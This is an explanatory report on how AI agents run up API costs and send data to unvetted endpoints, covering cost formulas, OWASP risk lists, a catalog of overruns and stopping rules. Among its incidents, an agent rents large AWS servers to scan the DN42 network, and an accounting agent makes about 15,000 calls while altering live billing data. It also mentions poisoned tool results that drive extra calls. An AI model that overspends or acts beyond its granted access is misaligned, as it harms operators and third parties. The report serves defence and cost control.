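# Unverified endpoints and runaway API spending by AI agents: how they happen, and how vetting and spending caps limit them

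## How an agent's tool calls create costs and exposure

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and repeating until it or the software around it ends the loop. Many of its actions are requests to outside services, such as searching the web, querying a database, converting a document or calling a second language model, and many of these services charge for each use. Operators let the agent choose its own requests because they can rarely list in advance every step a task will need. With that freedom, the agent may send data to a service that nobody responsible for the agent has checked, or spend heavily for little or no improvement. Both failures stem from how the loop works and how operators score the agent's results.

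### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The host, meaning the software that runs an agent, sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a program or use an outside service. The host carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the enlarged prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

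*Tool use with Claude*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes how the model returns the name of a function and its arguments, and the operator's code runs the function and sends back the result. The operator can therefore refuse each call before it runs. Anthropic also offers server tools, such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. Because the operator's code doesn't execute the individual searches, the operator's main decision is whether to offer the tool in the first place.

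This basic loop does not track spending. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, including any sub-agents it starts. It continues until the model produces a final answer, unless the host sets a limit.

### What leaves the system and what comes back

Each pass through the loop usually sends information to two recipients, one of which is the model provider. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, including the instructions, the user's messages, and the earlier tool calls and their results. If the agent reads a customer's file at its third step, Codex sends the contents to the provider at the fourth step and every step after it. The request also includes an authorization header, which typically contains the secret key that identifies the paying account. Bolin adds that users can configure the address Codex sends requests to, and that any server with the same interface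 will work. Changing one line in a settings file can therefore send the full history to a different company's server.

The other recipient is the service behind the tool. Its endpoint, the network address where it accepts requests, receives arguments written by the model, which can include anything in the model's context. The host may also attach a password or access key. An endpoint is unverified when nobody responsible for the agent has checked who operates it, how it behaves and what it charges. Suppose an agent has to extract tables from a supplier's contract and finds, through a search, a free service that does this faster than the approved one. A single call sends the contract to an unknown operator, and the host cannot retrieve it afterwards.

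An agent with few tools can still reach many endpoints, because a single tool for running shell commands or fetching any web address gives it access to every service that the network permits. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, advises developers in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to avoid such open-ended tools where possible. Restrictions on one tool may also not apply to others. The sandbox, or restricted environment, that Codex describes to the model applies only to Codex's own shell tool. It does not cover tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard, and those tools have to supply their own guardrails.

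A tool call returns text, and the agent may act on it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that hosts present tool results to the model as useful context even though outsiders supplied them. The protocol recommends that clients check structured results against a declared format, but a result that fits the format can still lead the agent to make further calls. Attackers can exploit this, and an honest service can also prompt more calls by accident. For example, a search tool that reports forty more pages of results gives the agent a plausible reason to fetch them.

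### Metered billing and the growth of input

A metered API is a service that programs call and that charges for each unit used. For language models the unit is the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Providers charge one price for input tokens, which cover everything the host sends, and another, usually higher, for output tokens, which the model writes. For example, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic also counts tool names, descriptions and formats as input, and charges separately for some server tools, such as a fee for each web search. Outside services bill any fees of their own separately.

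Since the host sends the accumulated history with every call, a long run costs far more than its number of calls would suggest. Let the starting prompt have P tokens and the average tool result T tokens. The first model call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and the k-th P + (k − 1)T. The sum over N calls is

total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

Zhang and colleagues give the same expression, which omits the text the model adds to the history. The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, because each result is included in the input of every later call.

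Suppose the starting prompt (P) is 2,000 tokens and each tool result (T) is 1,500, both modest figures, at an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens. Ten calls process 87,500 tokens and cost $0.26. A hundred calls process 7,625,000 tokens and cost $22.88, so ten times as many calls cost 87 times as much. The first result alone accounts for 148,500 tokens of input by the end of the hundred calls. A larger starting prompt matters less. Another 1,000 tokens of tool descriptions would add 100,000 tokens, or $0.30, to the hundred-call run.

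Prompt caching lowers these prices. The provider stores the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the normal price to read it back. Reading costs even less on some recent models, at a twentieth of the normal price on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows the same example at the one-tenth rate, assuming that the earlier history is in the cache for every call after the first.

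| Model calls | Total input tokens | Input tokens in the last call | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87,500 | 15,500 | $0.26 | $0.08 |
| 100 | 7,625,000 | 150,500 | $22.88 | $2.81 |
| 200 | 30,250,000 | 300,500 | $90.75 | $10.11 |

Caching greatly reduces the cost, but the cost still grows faster than the number of calls. Doubling the run from 100 to 200 calls multiplies the cached cost by 3.6. A tenfold discount on repeated text therefore buys only about three times as many calls for the same money, since the cached run reaches $22.88 a little after its three-hundredth call. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of sampling the model linear rather than quadratic, but this describes computation, not billing. If a provider charges for each cached token on each call, the bill still has a quadratic term.

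Caches also miss. In Codex, changing the list of tools in the middle of a conversation makes the stored text useless, and an MCP server can change that list at any time. In the example, a miss at the hundredth call would raise that call's price from about $0.05 to $0.56.

Hosts can also slow the growth by compacting the history. Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter list of items once the token count passes a threshold. This keeps any single call from growing much past the threshold, so the total rises roughly in line with the number of calls, though each call stays expensive. Deleting old results would be even cheaper, but later steps often depend on them.

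### An objective with no weight on cost or risk

The arithmetic explains why a long run is expensive. It does not explain why an agent would continue one for little benefit, or prefer an unknown service to an approved one. For that it helps to write down what the operator rewards. Let Q be the quality of the result, with speed counted as part of it, C the money spent and R the expected harm from exposure. A reasonable objective is

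U = Q − λC − μR

where λ (lambda) is the weight on money and μ (mu) the weight on risk. Another call is worth making only if the quality it adds exceeds λ times its cost plus μ times its added risk.

If the operator scores the agent on quality and speed alone, both weights are zero, U equals Q, and a call is worth making whenever it adds any quality. Suppose the hundredth call in the uncached example, which costs about $0.45 in input, would raise a report's score by 0.1 points out of 100. With λ at one point per dollar, the call would have to add 0.45 points to be worth making, so the agent should stop. With λ at zero, the call would be worth making even at $450. The objective also favours the fast table-extraction service, an unknown endpoint, because it saves a few seconds and the contract's exposure has zero weight.

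A language model does not literally compute this expression before each call. Its training or instructions may make it hesitate over a large purchase or a confidential file. But an operator who relies on that hesitation is relying on behaviour that the score does not reward and may penalise, since a cautious agent can finish later or with a slightly worse result. Scores based on completion also do not show the damage. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in 39 of 50 runs where an agent lost a required security protection after a tool failure, it still completed the task.

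Adding the weights is not enough if the agent cannot see the quantities they multiply. Zhang and colleagues call this "local cost blindness". The agent selects tools based on the state of the task, while the host holds the total spend and the budget. Unless the host passes on the running total, even an agent with a sensible λ has no C to apply it to. R is harder still, because nobody has an estimate of it for an unverified endpoint. An operator can avoid part of this difficulty by replacing the weights with constraints, so that the agent maximises Q while keeping C below a fixed budget and using only endpoints on an allowlist, a list of permitted endpoints with all others refused. The host can enforce both constraints without knowing how the agent values anything.

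### Similar bills from faults and attacks

A large bill can have causes other than a faulty objective. A software fault can produce one, as when a host resends a request after every timeout even though the service had already answered the first. An attacker can also deliberately run up charges that the victim must pay, which security researchers call denial of wallet. In the case of zero weights, the code works as its developers intended and no outsider interferes, but the agent keeps buying small improvements because its objective does not penalize the spending.

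Forcepoint, a data security company, also warns in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that a badly configured automation or a long session can run up costs without an attacker, so existing security measures are unlikely to detect it. Forcepoint has an interest in the problem, and the article gives no figures on how often it occurs, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because software that looks for intruders will not detect spending that involves none.

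The record of calls is more informative than the invoice about the cause of excess spending. Identical requests followed by identical errors suggest a fault in the code. Charges on the operator's key that match no call in the host's log suggest that someone has stolen the key. Different, sensible calls with shrinking gains suggest that the agent's objective ignores cost. These causes can also combine, since a malicious tool that keeps offering apparent progress works best against an agent that accepts any progress regardless of cost. A spending limit can halt the spending in every case, but the repairs differ. A developer fixes faulty code, a security team revokes a stolen key, and the operator has to change what the agent is scored on if its objective ignores cost.

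### The OWASP categories

OWASP's 2023 list of risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs use one another's services, includes "unrestricted resource consumption" (API4:2023). Palo Alto Networks describes its effects as denial of service, degraded performance and significant costs from cloud infrastructure or third-party services. According to the guide *Unrestricted Resource Consumption*, OWASP counts a missing spending limit at a third-party provider as a weakness in itself. Another entry on the list, unsafe consumption of APIs, concerns what an application accepts from the services it calls, so it is more relevant to unverified endpoints.

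A separate OWASP list covers applications built on language models. Its third version appeared on August 4, 2026, and moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third and "unbounded consumption" from tenth to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes excessive agency as a system having more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. An agent that can fetch any address when its task requires three known services fits that description. Unbounded consumption means that an application allows excessive and uncontrolled use of the model, which can cause financial loss, among other harms.

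Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the new list, reports that OWASP now frames unbounded consumption in terms of cost asymmetry: an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. OWASP now recommends spending caps, token-aware controls, and circuit breakers that halt an individual agent. According to Invicti, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough. The growth formula gives one reason. The hundredth call in the example processes 75 times as many tokens as the first, but a request counter treats them as equal.

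Neither OWASP category, excessive agency or unbounded consumption, quite describes an agent that works properly and still overspends. OWASP's fuller 2025 text defines excessive agency by damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, but an agent may pay for a trivial improvement because of output that is entirely expected. Every example scenario in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* involves an attacker. The recommended limits still apply when there is no attacker, because a host can refuse a call without knowing why it was made.

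The new rankings are weaker evidence of how often such failures occur. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners made up three quarters of the weighting, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases made up the rest. A company whose agent overspent without an attacker or a software flaw would have little reason to report it to those databases.

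## How runaway spending happens: recorded incidents and their causes

Companies rarely publish unexpected bills, so the public record of runaway spending is limited and uneven. Much of it consists of fault reports from users of open-source agent software. A few people have also written about bills they paid or watched someone else run up, and security firms occasionally describe an unnamed client's case. The fault reports are more useful for understanding what goes wrong inside a program, while the individual cases show how quickly money was spent and where a limit would have stopped it.

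### Khan's catalog of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogs 63 confirmed overruns from 21 projects, dating from 2023 to April 2026. Most of the projects are frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. All of them keep their code on GitHub, where users can publicly report faults as "issues". To qualify, a project needed at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and either some kind of budget or token limit or an issue whose title mentioned runaway cost.

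Khan searched these projects' issues in two rounds for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". In the wider round, automated queries returned about 950 candidates, a language model screened them for relevance to cost, and a human rater read the rest and kept 76. In the narrower round, a person searched by hand and kept 33 issues, about 83% of those found. To be kept, an issue had to include a dollar loss or a multiplication of tokens, a description of a specific mechanism, or a maintainer's admission of the wider problem. After later additions and some renumbering, the catalog had 110 rows, each with a quotation from the issue.

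The 63 overruns count as confirmed because in each one a user reported excess cost with symptoms that others could reproduce. The other 47 entries are supplementary and concern missing safeguards. In 28, a maintainer acknowledged that the software had no working budget control. In another 14, a user asked for one, and the remaining 5 are borderline.

The sums are modest. The largest, about $2,150 from a single user, accounts for most of the catalog's monetary total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Individual developers paid and reported these bills themselves, and nobody audited the invoices.

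Khan also observes that maintainers often fix such faults within a day or two of a report, but that no case in the catalog shows an overrun prevented before any user had paid. The absence of prevented overruns largely reflects how the cases were collected, since people file issues when something has gone wrong and have nothing to report when a limit works.

### Eight causes

Khan sorted all 110 rows, including the supplementary ones, into eight causes.

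| Cause | What the program does | Rows | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | Repeats a failing step with no effective limit on attempts | 27 | 12 |
| Poor cost visibility | Miscounts or fails to report what its calls cost | 22 | 9 |
| Context growth | Sends longer and longer prompts | 13 | 7 |
| Storage growth | Saves and processes more data than the task needs | 13 | 5 |
| Missing budget control | Offers no limit on total spending, or a broken one | 12 | 6 |
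| Delegation fan-out | Starts sub-agents that jointly exceed a shared budget | 11 | 6 |
| Dropped settings | Accepts a setting but never sends it to the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Costly images and other media | Turns a file into a very large number of tokens | 6 | 2 |

In a retry loop, a tool returns an error, the host passes it to the model, and the model tries again. Retrying works when the fault is temporary, such as a busy server, but if the input is malformed, every attempt fails for the same reason. Each attempt may cost only a few cents at first, but the cost rises as error messages accumulate in the history.

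In both Claude Code rows, the program got stuck in a loop, repeatedly compacting its history, a step that normally lowers the bill. The activity log for one of these incidents references at least ten other issues with the same pattern, filed between August and December 2025.

Delegation fan-out can cause overspending when sub-agents that share a budget make calls at the same time. Suppose three sub-agents share a budget with $10 left, and each is about to make a $4 call. Each checks the balance, sees $10 and goes ahead, because none of them records its spending until its own call returns. Together they spend $12. Every sub-agent checked the balance as required, and a test with one agent would never reveal the fault. Khan reproduced this race condition in an experiment on spending caps.

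Context also grows in places an operator may not check. DSPy, a framework that tunes prompts automatically, puts training examples into the prompts it builds, and in one case this caused a 70% overshoot before the finished agent had done any work. In smolagents, an agent library, the history grows with each step. A maintainer said the team chose not to truncate steps because doing so would introduce silent errors. That is a fair reason, but users pay for the extra tokens. The largest single call in the catalog came from a component that observes the agent's work. The component used up to 2 million tokens at once, which costs $6 at $3 per million.

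Images raise costs when software converts them into base64, a way of writing a file as ordinary characters, and sends them to the model as text. In one issue, a single image overflowed the model's context 31 times over. A growing agent memory or database also raises costs, because the operator pays to process whatever the agent saves and may pay again each time the agent retrieves it.

Poor cost visibility, the second most common label, adds to spending by letting other faults run for longer. Many providers send an answer in pieces and report the token count at the end. If the host cancels the answer partway through, the count may never arrive, and the host may record no usage for a call that the provider charges for. A budget check that relies on the host's total will then permit more spending than the operator intended.

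Frameworks with no budget control often have a step limit, and Khan found operators using it as a substitute. It is a poor substitute because it limits the number of calls but not the price of each one. Dropped settings are harder to detect because the operator sets an option correctly and the framework accepts it with no error, but the request goes to the provider without it.

### Why the catalog gives no rate

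Khan chose projects partly because they showed signs of budget failures, then searched them for words people use to describe such failures. This method can show that the problem exists and recurs in software from independent teams, but not how often agents overspend, because nobody counted the runs that went well. The yearly totals don't show that rate either. They rise from 18 rows in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, with 15 in the first four months of 2026, but the number of agent projects and users also grew over that period, and Khan does not read the figures as an acceleration.

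As a partial check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without the cost-related filter, retrieved 3,461 issues and read 186 of them in full. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one candidate case, and the four main causes appeared again, so they are less likely to be an artefact of the original selection. However, the check still counted projects rather than runs, and only one person classified the cases, many from the title and first comment alone.

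The counts by cause are also soft. Two raters sorted the rows independently, and Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of rows on which the raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for the eight causes was 0.44, less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The raters agreed well on poor cost visibility (0.78) and on images and other media (0.65), but less well on the other causes. Some disagreement is understandable, since a retry loop also makes the context grow and a rater could defend either label. Retry loops outnumber poor cost visibility by only five rows, so another rater might well reverse their order.

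Khan reports a much higher kappa, 0.837, for a different set of labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. This does not support the count of 63 confirmed cases, because the labels do not correspond to that count. The catalog labels 82 rows as fixed or unfixed bugs, and Khan describes the division into 63 confirmed cases and 47 others as an editorial grouping that no single filter on the published data reproduces. The dates also seem inconsistent, though this is a smaller problem. Khan places the two rounds of collection, 109 rows in all, in the summer and autumn of 2025, yet 15 rows are from 2026. These discrepancies make "63" and "27 of 110" approximate, but they do not undermine the individual issues, which anyone can look up.

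### The DN42 scan

The catalog contains little about agents that can rent equipment, and the best account of one comes from a bystander, Lan Tian (2026). *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* describes what happened when an agent tried to join DN42, a volunteer network where hobbyists practise the techniques that keep the internet connected.

On May 9, 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened an issue on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. It introduced itself as a "friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to connect to the network and create an index of it. The agent asked an administrator to do the registration, because its instructions did not allow it to write code in repositories. It added that the key it had been given for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers by the hour, would expire the following week. The volunteers told it to read the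 registration guide and closed the issue.

The agent later submitted its own registration request and rented five large AWS servers for the scan. Members of the network had worried from the start that an "index" would involve probing their machines, and some now set out to confuse the agent and run up its costs. Lan Tian's headings include "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (AWS charges for egress, or outgoing data). Some members also tried tarpits, traps that feed an automated visitor endless material.

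The operator shut the agent down after about a day. Logan Kelly, writing on the vendor Waxell's blog, says the operator explained on the registration request that the charges had grown too high. The AWS bill was $6,531.30, according to a message sent to the DN42 mailing list soon afterwards. It later came down to $1,894, so "bankrupted" in the title is best read as a joke.

More servers could not have completed the job. One of the address blocks that Lan Tian's post discusses, fd00::/8, contains 2^120 addresses, or about 1.3 × 10^36. At a billion addresses a second, an exhaustive scan would take around 4 × 10^19 years. An agent can scan a useful sample of such a block, but it has to decide when the sample is large enough, and this agent had a deadline and a working key but no budget.

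The operator could first have limited spending when issuing the AWS key, before the agent started. AWS lets account holders restrict which kinds of server a key can start. With such a restriction, the agent's request for its first large server would have failed and cost nothing. A cap on language-model tokens would not have prevented most of this bill, because a rented server keeps incurring charges while the agent is idle. The key's expiry date would not have limited spending adequately either. Spread over one day, the original bill comes to about $272 an hour, and at that rate it would have reached roughly $46,000 in a week. Even then, an expired key only blocks new requests, and servers that are already running stay on.

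Kelly points out that the public can't inspect the original issue or the mailing-list message, so the story rests on Lan Tian's account and on what the operator chose to report. The incident is also not a clear case of an agent overspending by itself, since several people were trying to make the bill larger and nobody has worked out how much of it they caused.

### The accounting agent

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which draws on the Google security consultancy's work for clients, describes a much faster loss. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, an accounting agent in that incident made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The incident involved no attacker, but it cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

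Churchill (2026) retells the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and given it read and write access to its billing databases. The agent came to a record with a corrupted null value, a damaged entry where the database should have held a valid empty field. It called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, each requiring more paid calls, until someone caught it.

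This is a retry loop in Khan's terms, but an unusually fast one. The agent averaged at least 250 calls a minute at about $3.33 each, or about $833 a minute. A single agent that waits for a language model to answer before sending its next request would struggle to reach that rate, about four calls a second, so if these were calls to a language model, the loop was probably running many of them at once.

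A limit could first have applied when the formatting tool failed. If the agent had been required to pass a record to a person after three tries, the episode would have ended after a handful of calls. Without that rule, a $500 spending cap would have taken effect after about 150 calls, in the first 36 seconds. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, argues for both measures and adds that a dashboard or an alert would have helped little because the run could be over before anyone read it, which seems right at this speed.

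However, a spending cap would not have prevented the disrupted transactions, because the agent could alter live billing data from its first call, and even 36 seconds may be long enough to do harm. The remedy was to let the agent propose corrections and have someone else apply them.

The case comes from Mandiant, a consultancy with direct access to its clients, so it is stronger evidence than a rumour. But the client is anonymous, and outsiders have no call log they could use to check the cause.

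### A smaller bill, told by the person who paid it

*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a loss of just under $500. Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, had asked Codex to revive an ambitious project after a glitch erased its earlier conversations. The agent, running on a computer at home, began to review the same data repeatedly while Albergotti spent two weeks in Europe with a poor connection. The account automatically bought another $5 of credit whenever its balance ran out, which happened more than 20 times on some days.

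Prepaid credit limits spending to the balance, but the automatic top-up removed that limit. The first remaining limit that could have stopped the spending was a maximum number of top-ups, which Albergotti had never set and now recommends. The explanation that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally" came from Codex itself, and a model's account of why an earlier run went wrong is a guess unless the logs support it.

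### Large bills with other causes

Axios reported the largest figure in circulation, a company's $500 million bill for one month of Claude use, based on a consultant's description of one unnamed client. That sourcing is too weak to support any estimate of what companies usually spend. The spending came from many employees who had no limits on their use, not from a runaway agent. If the company had 50,000 employees, the bill would average $10,000 each, and perhaps no single run would have looked alarming. In that case, a cap on each run would have done little, but a monthly limit for each employee or department would have worked.

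Theft has also led to large bills. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who resold access to AI models and used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is over 1,000 calls a minute at roughly $2 each. The case shows how much spending a provider will allow on one customer's account in a working day, though it isn't evidence about how agents behave.

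According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, attackers took an API key in March from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 of credits over three weeks before METR noticed. A model developer had donated the credits, so there was no invoice to alert METR, which also had no way at the time to put a spending limit on a key. Its staff were used to heavy consumption and odd errors from their normal work. An organisation that runs many agents has much the same problem, because the more it normally spends, the larger an abnormal bill has to be to stand out.

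### Figures with no incident behind them

Articles about agent costs often repeat the story of a loop that ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, but twenty articles that tell one story are evidence of at most one incident. Even careful reporting can make one incident look like several. Mandiant described the $50,000 loop, Help Net Security reported on Mandiant's description, and Churchill wrote about the report and clearly attributed each fact. A reader counting search results would still find three sources, and a less careful writer could easily drop the attribution later. A figure like the $47,000 is only as reliable as the account of whoever paid the bill, so that account is worth checking before basing a budget on the figure.

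Vendors' simulations also produce figures that can be mistaken for recorded losses. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a Forcepoint demonstration in which a research agent read a poisoned source, then made 500 tool calls and spent $10. Forcepoint set both the 500-call limit and the price of $0.02 per call, so the $10 follows from its assumptions. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen a real example of this attack. Some vendors also publish "indexes" of losses modelled from assumed prices and usage, which are not records of incidents either.

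*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, classifies 137 incidents in which an agent caused real-world damage. It counts 19 of them (14%) as financial harm in its text but only 10 (7%) in its chart. The category also mixes runaway API bills with trading agents that lost their owners' capital. On either count, deleted data and code were far more common than lost money, though people may be more willing to report a deleted database than an embarrassing bill.

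### Estimating the worst case

Since no source gives a rate, an operator cannot calculate the expected loss from runaway spending. The largest plausible loss is easier to estimate, and it needs only four numbers:

worst-case loss = cost per call × calls per minute × parallel agents × minutes until someone can stop it

The accounting agent fits this. If we treat the reported calls as one stream, its bill was $3.33 × 250 × 1 × 60, or about $50,000.

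In the previous section's example of a long run, the hundredth call cost about $0.45 in input without caching. At that price, a planned deployment of five agents that each make six calls a minute would spend $13.50 a minute. The total would depend on how soon someone could intervene.

| Situation | Minutes until someone can stop it | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| A person is watching | 15 | $203 |
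| Overnight, 10 hours | 600 | $8,100 |
| Friday 6 p.m. to Monday 9 a.m. | 3,780 | $51,030 |
| Three weeks, as with METR's stolen key | 30,240 | $408,240 |

Each input needs a pessimistic value. For the cost per call, the price of the longest prompt the host will send is a better choice than the average from a successful test. That average is too low because runaway agents tend to have long histories. If the model accepts a million tokens at $3 per million, a full prompt costs $3 before any output, and the overnight figure rises from $8,100 to $54,000. Any fee the outside service charges is extra.

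Estimates of calls per minute should use the provider's rate limit or the service's fastest possible response time, rather than the agent's usual pace. A failing tool often returns its error immediately, so a broken run can make calls faster than a working one.

The number of parallel agents has to include every sub-agent the host permits. If an agent can start three others, and each new agent can do the same for three generations in all, the total is 40 agents, including the first. If the host sets no maximum, the number of agents has no upper bound, and only the provider's own limits keep the estimate finite.

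Stopping a run takes longer than receiving an alert, because someone has to read the alert, decide that the spending is wrong, find a person with the authority to revoke the key, and shut down anything still running. In the cases above, this took somewhat less than an hour in one, about a day in another, and three weeks in a third.

For agents that can rent servers, the formula uses each machine's price per minute instead of the cost per call and the calls per minute, because servers are billed by time. The DN42 bill averaged about $4.54 a minute over a day. That was slow compared with the accounting agent's rate, but the bill reached thousands of dollars because the charges continued overnight. For an agent that both calls a model and rents servers, the total is the sum of the two estimates.

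An operator can also calculate how long a person would have to react before the loss became unacceptable. If the limit is $500, the five agents in the example would reach it in 37 minutes, which is enough time for a person to respond during working hours. The accounting agent would reach it in 36 seconds.

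## Deciding when a further gain is worth another call

An operator who knows how much a run could lose still has to decide how much to spend on the task, which may justify a hundred paid calls or only one. The standard economic rule is to buy another call only while its expected marginal gain exceeds its price. Marginal gain is the improvement the call adds to what the agent already has. The price should include all the later costs the call causes, including the cost of the extra history that later calls will carry.

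### A task worth $20

Suppose a finished task is worth $20 to the person paying. Each attempt costs $1 and has an independent 30% chance of success, and a reliable test shows whether it worked. The expected gain from a single attempt is then 0.3 × $20, or $6.

If the operator has to order all the attempts in advance, perhaps because they run at the same time, the k-th attempt helps only when the k − 1 others before it fail. It therefore adds

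$20 × 0.3 × 0.7^(k−1) = $6 × 0.7^(k−1)

At a price of $1 per attempt, six attempts are worth buying, because the sixth adds $1.01 in expected value and the seventh adds only $0.71. Six attempts give an 88% chance of success and an expected profit of $11.65. Average returns are a poor guide to this decision, because twenty attempts would still return almost exactly $1 each on average, even though the twentieth adds less than a cent.

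Now suppose the agent makes one attempt at a time and stops when it succeeds. If the chance of success is known to be 30% every time, a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt, which is still worth $6 and costs $1. The rule therefore never gives the agent a reason to stop before it succeeds. Money already spent makes no difference, because stopping would not recover it. This is a good policy as long as the 30% figure is right. The agent needs 3.3 attempts on average, and fewer than 3% of runs need more than ten.

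Operators are rarely that certain. A file may be missing, or a question may have no answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance at the outset that the task is impossible, and a 50% chance that each attempt succeeds 30% of the time as before. Every failure is now evidence that the task is impossible. After n failures, the probability that it is possible is

q = 0.7^n / (1 + 0.7^n)

and the next attempt is worth q × $6. The table shows the expected gain from each attempt in the three cases.

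| Attempt | All ordered in advance | One at a time, 30% chance certain | One at a time, task may be impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $4.20 | $6.00 | $2.47 |
| 3 | $2.94 | $6.00 | $1.97 |
| 4 | $2.06 | $6.00 | $1.53 |
| 5 | $1.44 | $6.00 | $1.16 |
| 6 | $1.01 | $6.00 | $0.86 |
| 7 | $0.71 | $6.00 | $0.63 |

After five failures, the chance that the task is possible has fallen to 14%. A sixth attempt would cost more than its expected gain, so the agent should stop. Looking further ahead doesn't change this, since a sixth failure would make a seventh attempt worth even less.

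### Why a loop can look sensible at every step

An agent that gives every new attempt a 30% chance of success will always judge the next one worth buying. Someone reviewing any single step would agree, because paying $1 for an expected $6 is a good purchase. The agent's mistake is that it never revises its estimate after failures. If the chance really were 30%, twenty failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand runs. The accounting agent that tried one correction after another on a damaged record may have made this mistake, since each correction could have looked plausible by itself.

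Rising prices eventually stop such an agent, but far too late. Suppose each failure lengthens the history and adds 25 cents to the price of the next attempt. An agent certain that each attempt had a 30% chance of success would keep going until the price reached $6, at the 21st attempt. By then it would have spent $67.50 on a task worth $20. An agent that allowed for the task being impossible would stop after three failures, having spent $3.75.

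Operators can get the success rate of the next attempt directly from a log of past runs, without guessing how many tasks are impossible or finding out which ones are. Of 1,000 tasks like the one in the example, 584 would still be unsolved after five attempts: 500 impossible ones and 84 solvable ones. About 25 of the 584 would succeed on the sixth attempt, which is 4.3%, and 4.3% of $20 is $0.86.

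Looking only one call ahead can also make an agent stop too early. Suppose a report is worth $20, but only if it includes figures from two databases that charge $1 each. An agent that considered one call at a time would never make the first query, because that query adds no value without the second. The agent should instead compare stopping now with the best available plan for continuing.

### Calls that add little or nothing

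Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how often a call helps. They gave seven models the same tasks without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. The gain from calling is the second score minus the first. On a task that asked for descriptions of people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85. A policy with perfect hindsight would have searched on 39% and scored 0.94. The comparison suggests that GPT-5.5 made a reasonable number of searches, but often on the wrong questions.

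With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, searching lowered the factual rating of 32% of the answers that were good without it and improved 44% of those that were not good. Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the open models' internal activations. These were generally better than a model's own statement at predicting whether the model needed help, but they could not reliably predict whether a call would help, which the stopping rule depends on.

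Some models have a built-in bias toward calling tools. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six small open models on When2Call, a benchmark that includes requests where a call is the wrong response. The models did well when a request needed a call but much worse when it did not, so their overall accuracy was between 55% and 70%. In one example, a user asked for a song without naming it, and the model called the Spotify tool instead of asking which song.

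The researchers then identified internal features that accompany calling and features that accompany not calling. They took the difference in average strength between the two groups, m, and fitted the probability of a call as

Pr(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If only the features mattered, β₀ would be zero and a model with evenly balanced features would call half the time. In all six models β₀ was positive, so they favoured calling even when the features were balanced. Cancelling this offset raised accuracy on the no-call requests by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, with little loss on the others.

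This is good evidence of a bias in small models, but the correction changes activations inside the model, so an operator cannot apply it to a model that is available only through a provider's API. A model can also call too little. In the experiments by Wu, Lee and colleagues, Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when it had a choice, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83.

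### Recognising a hopeless run

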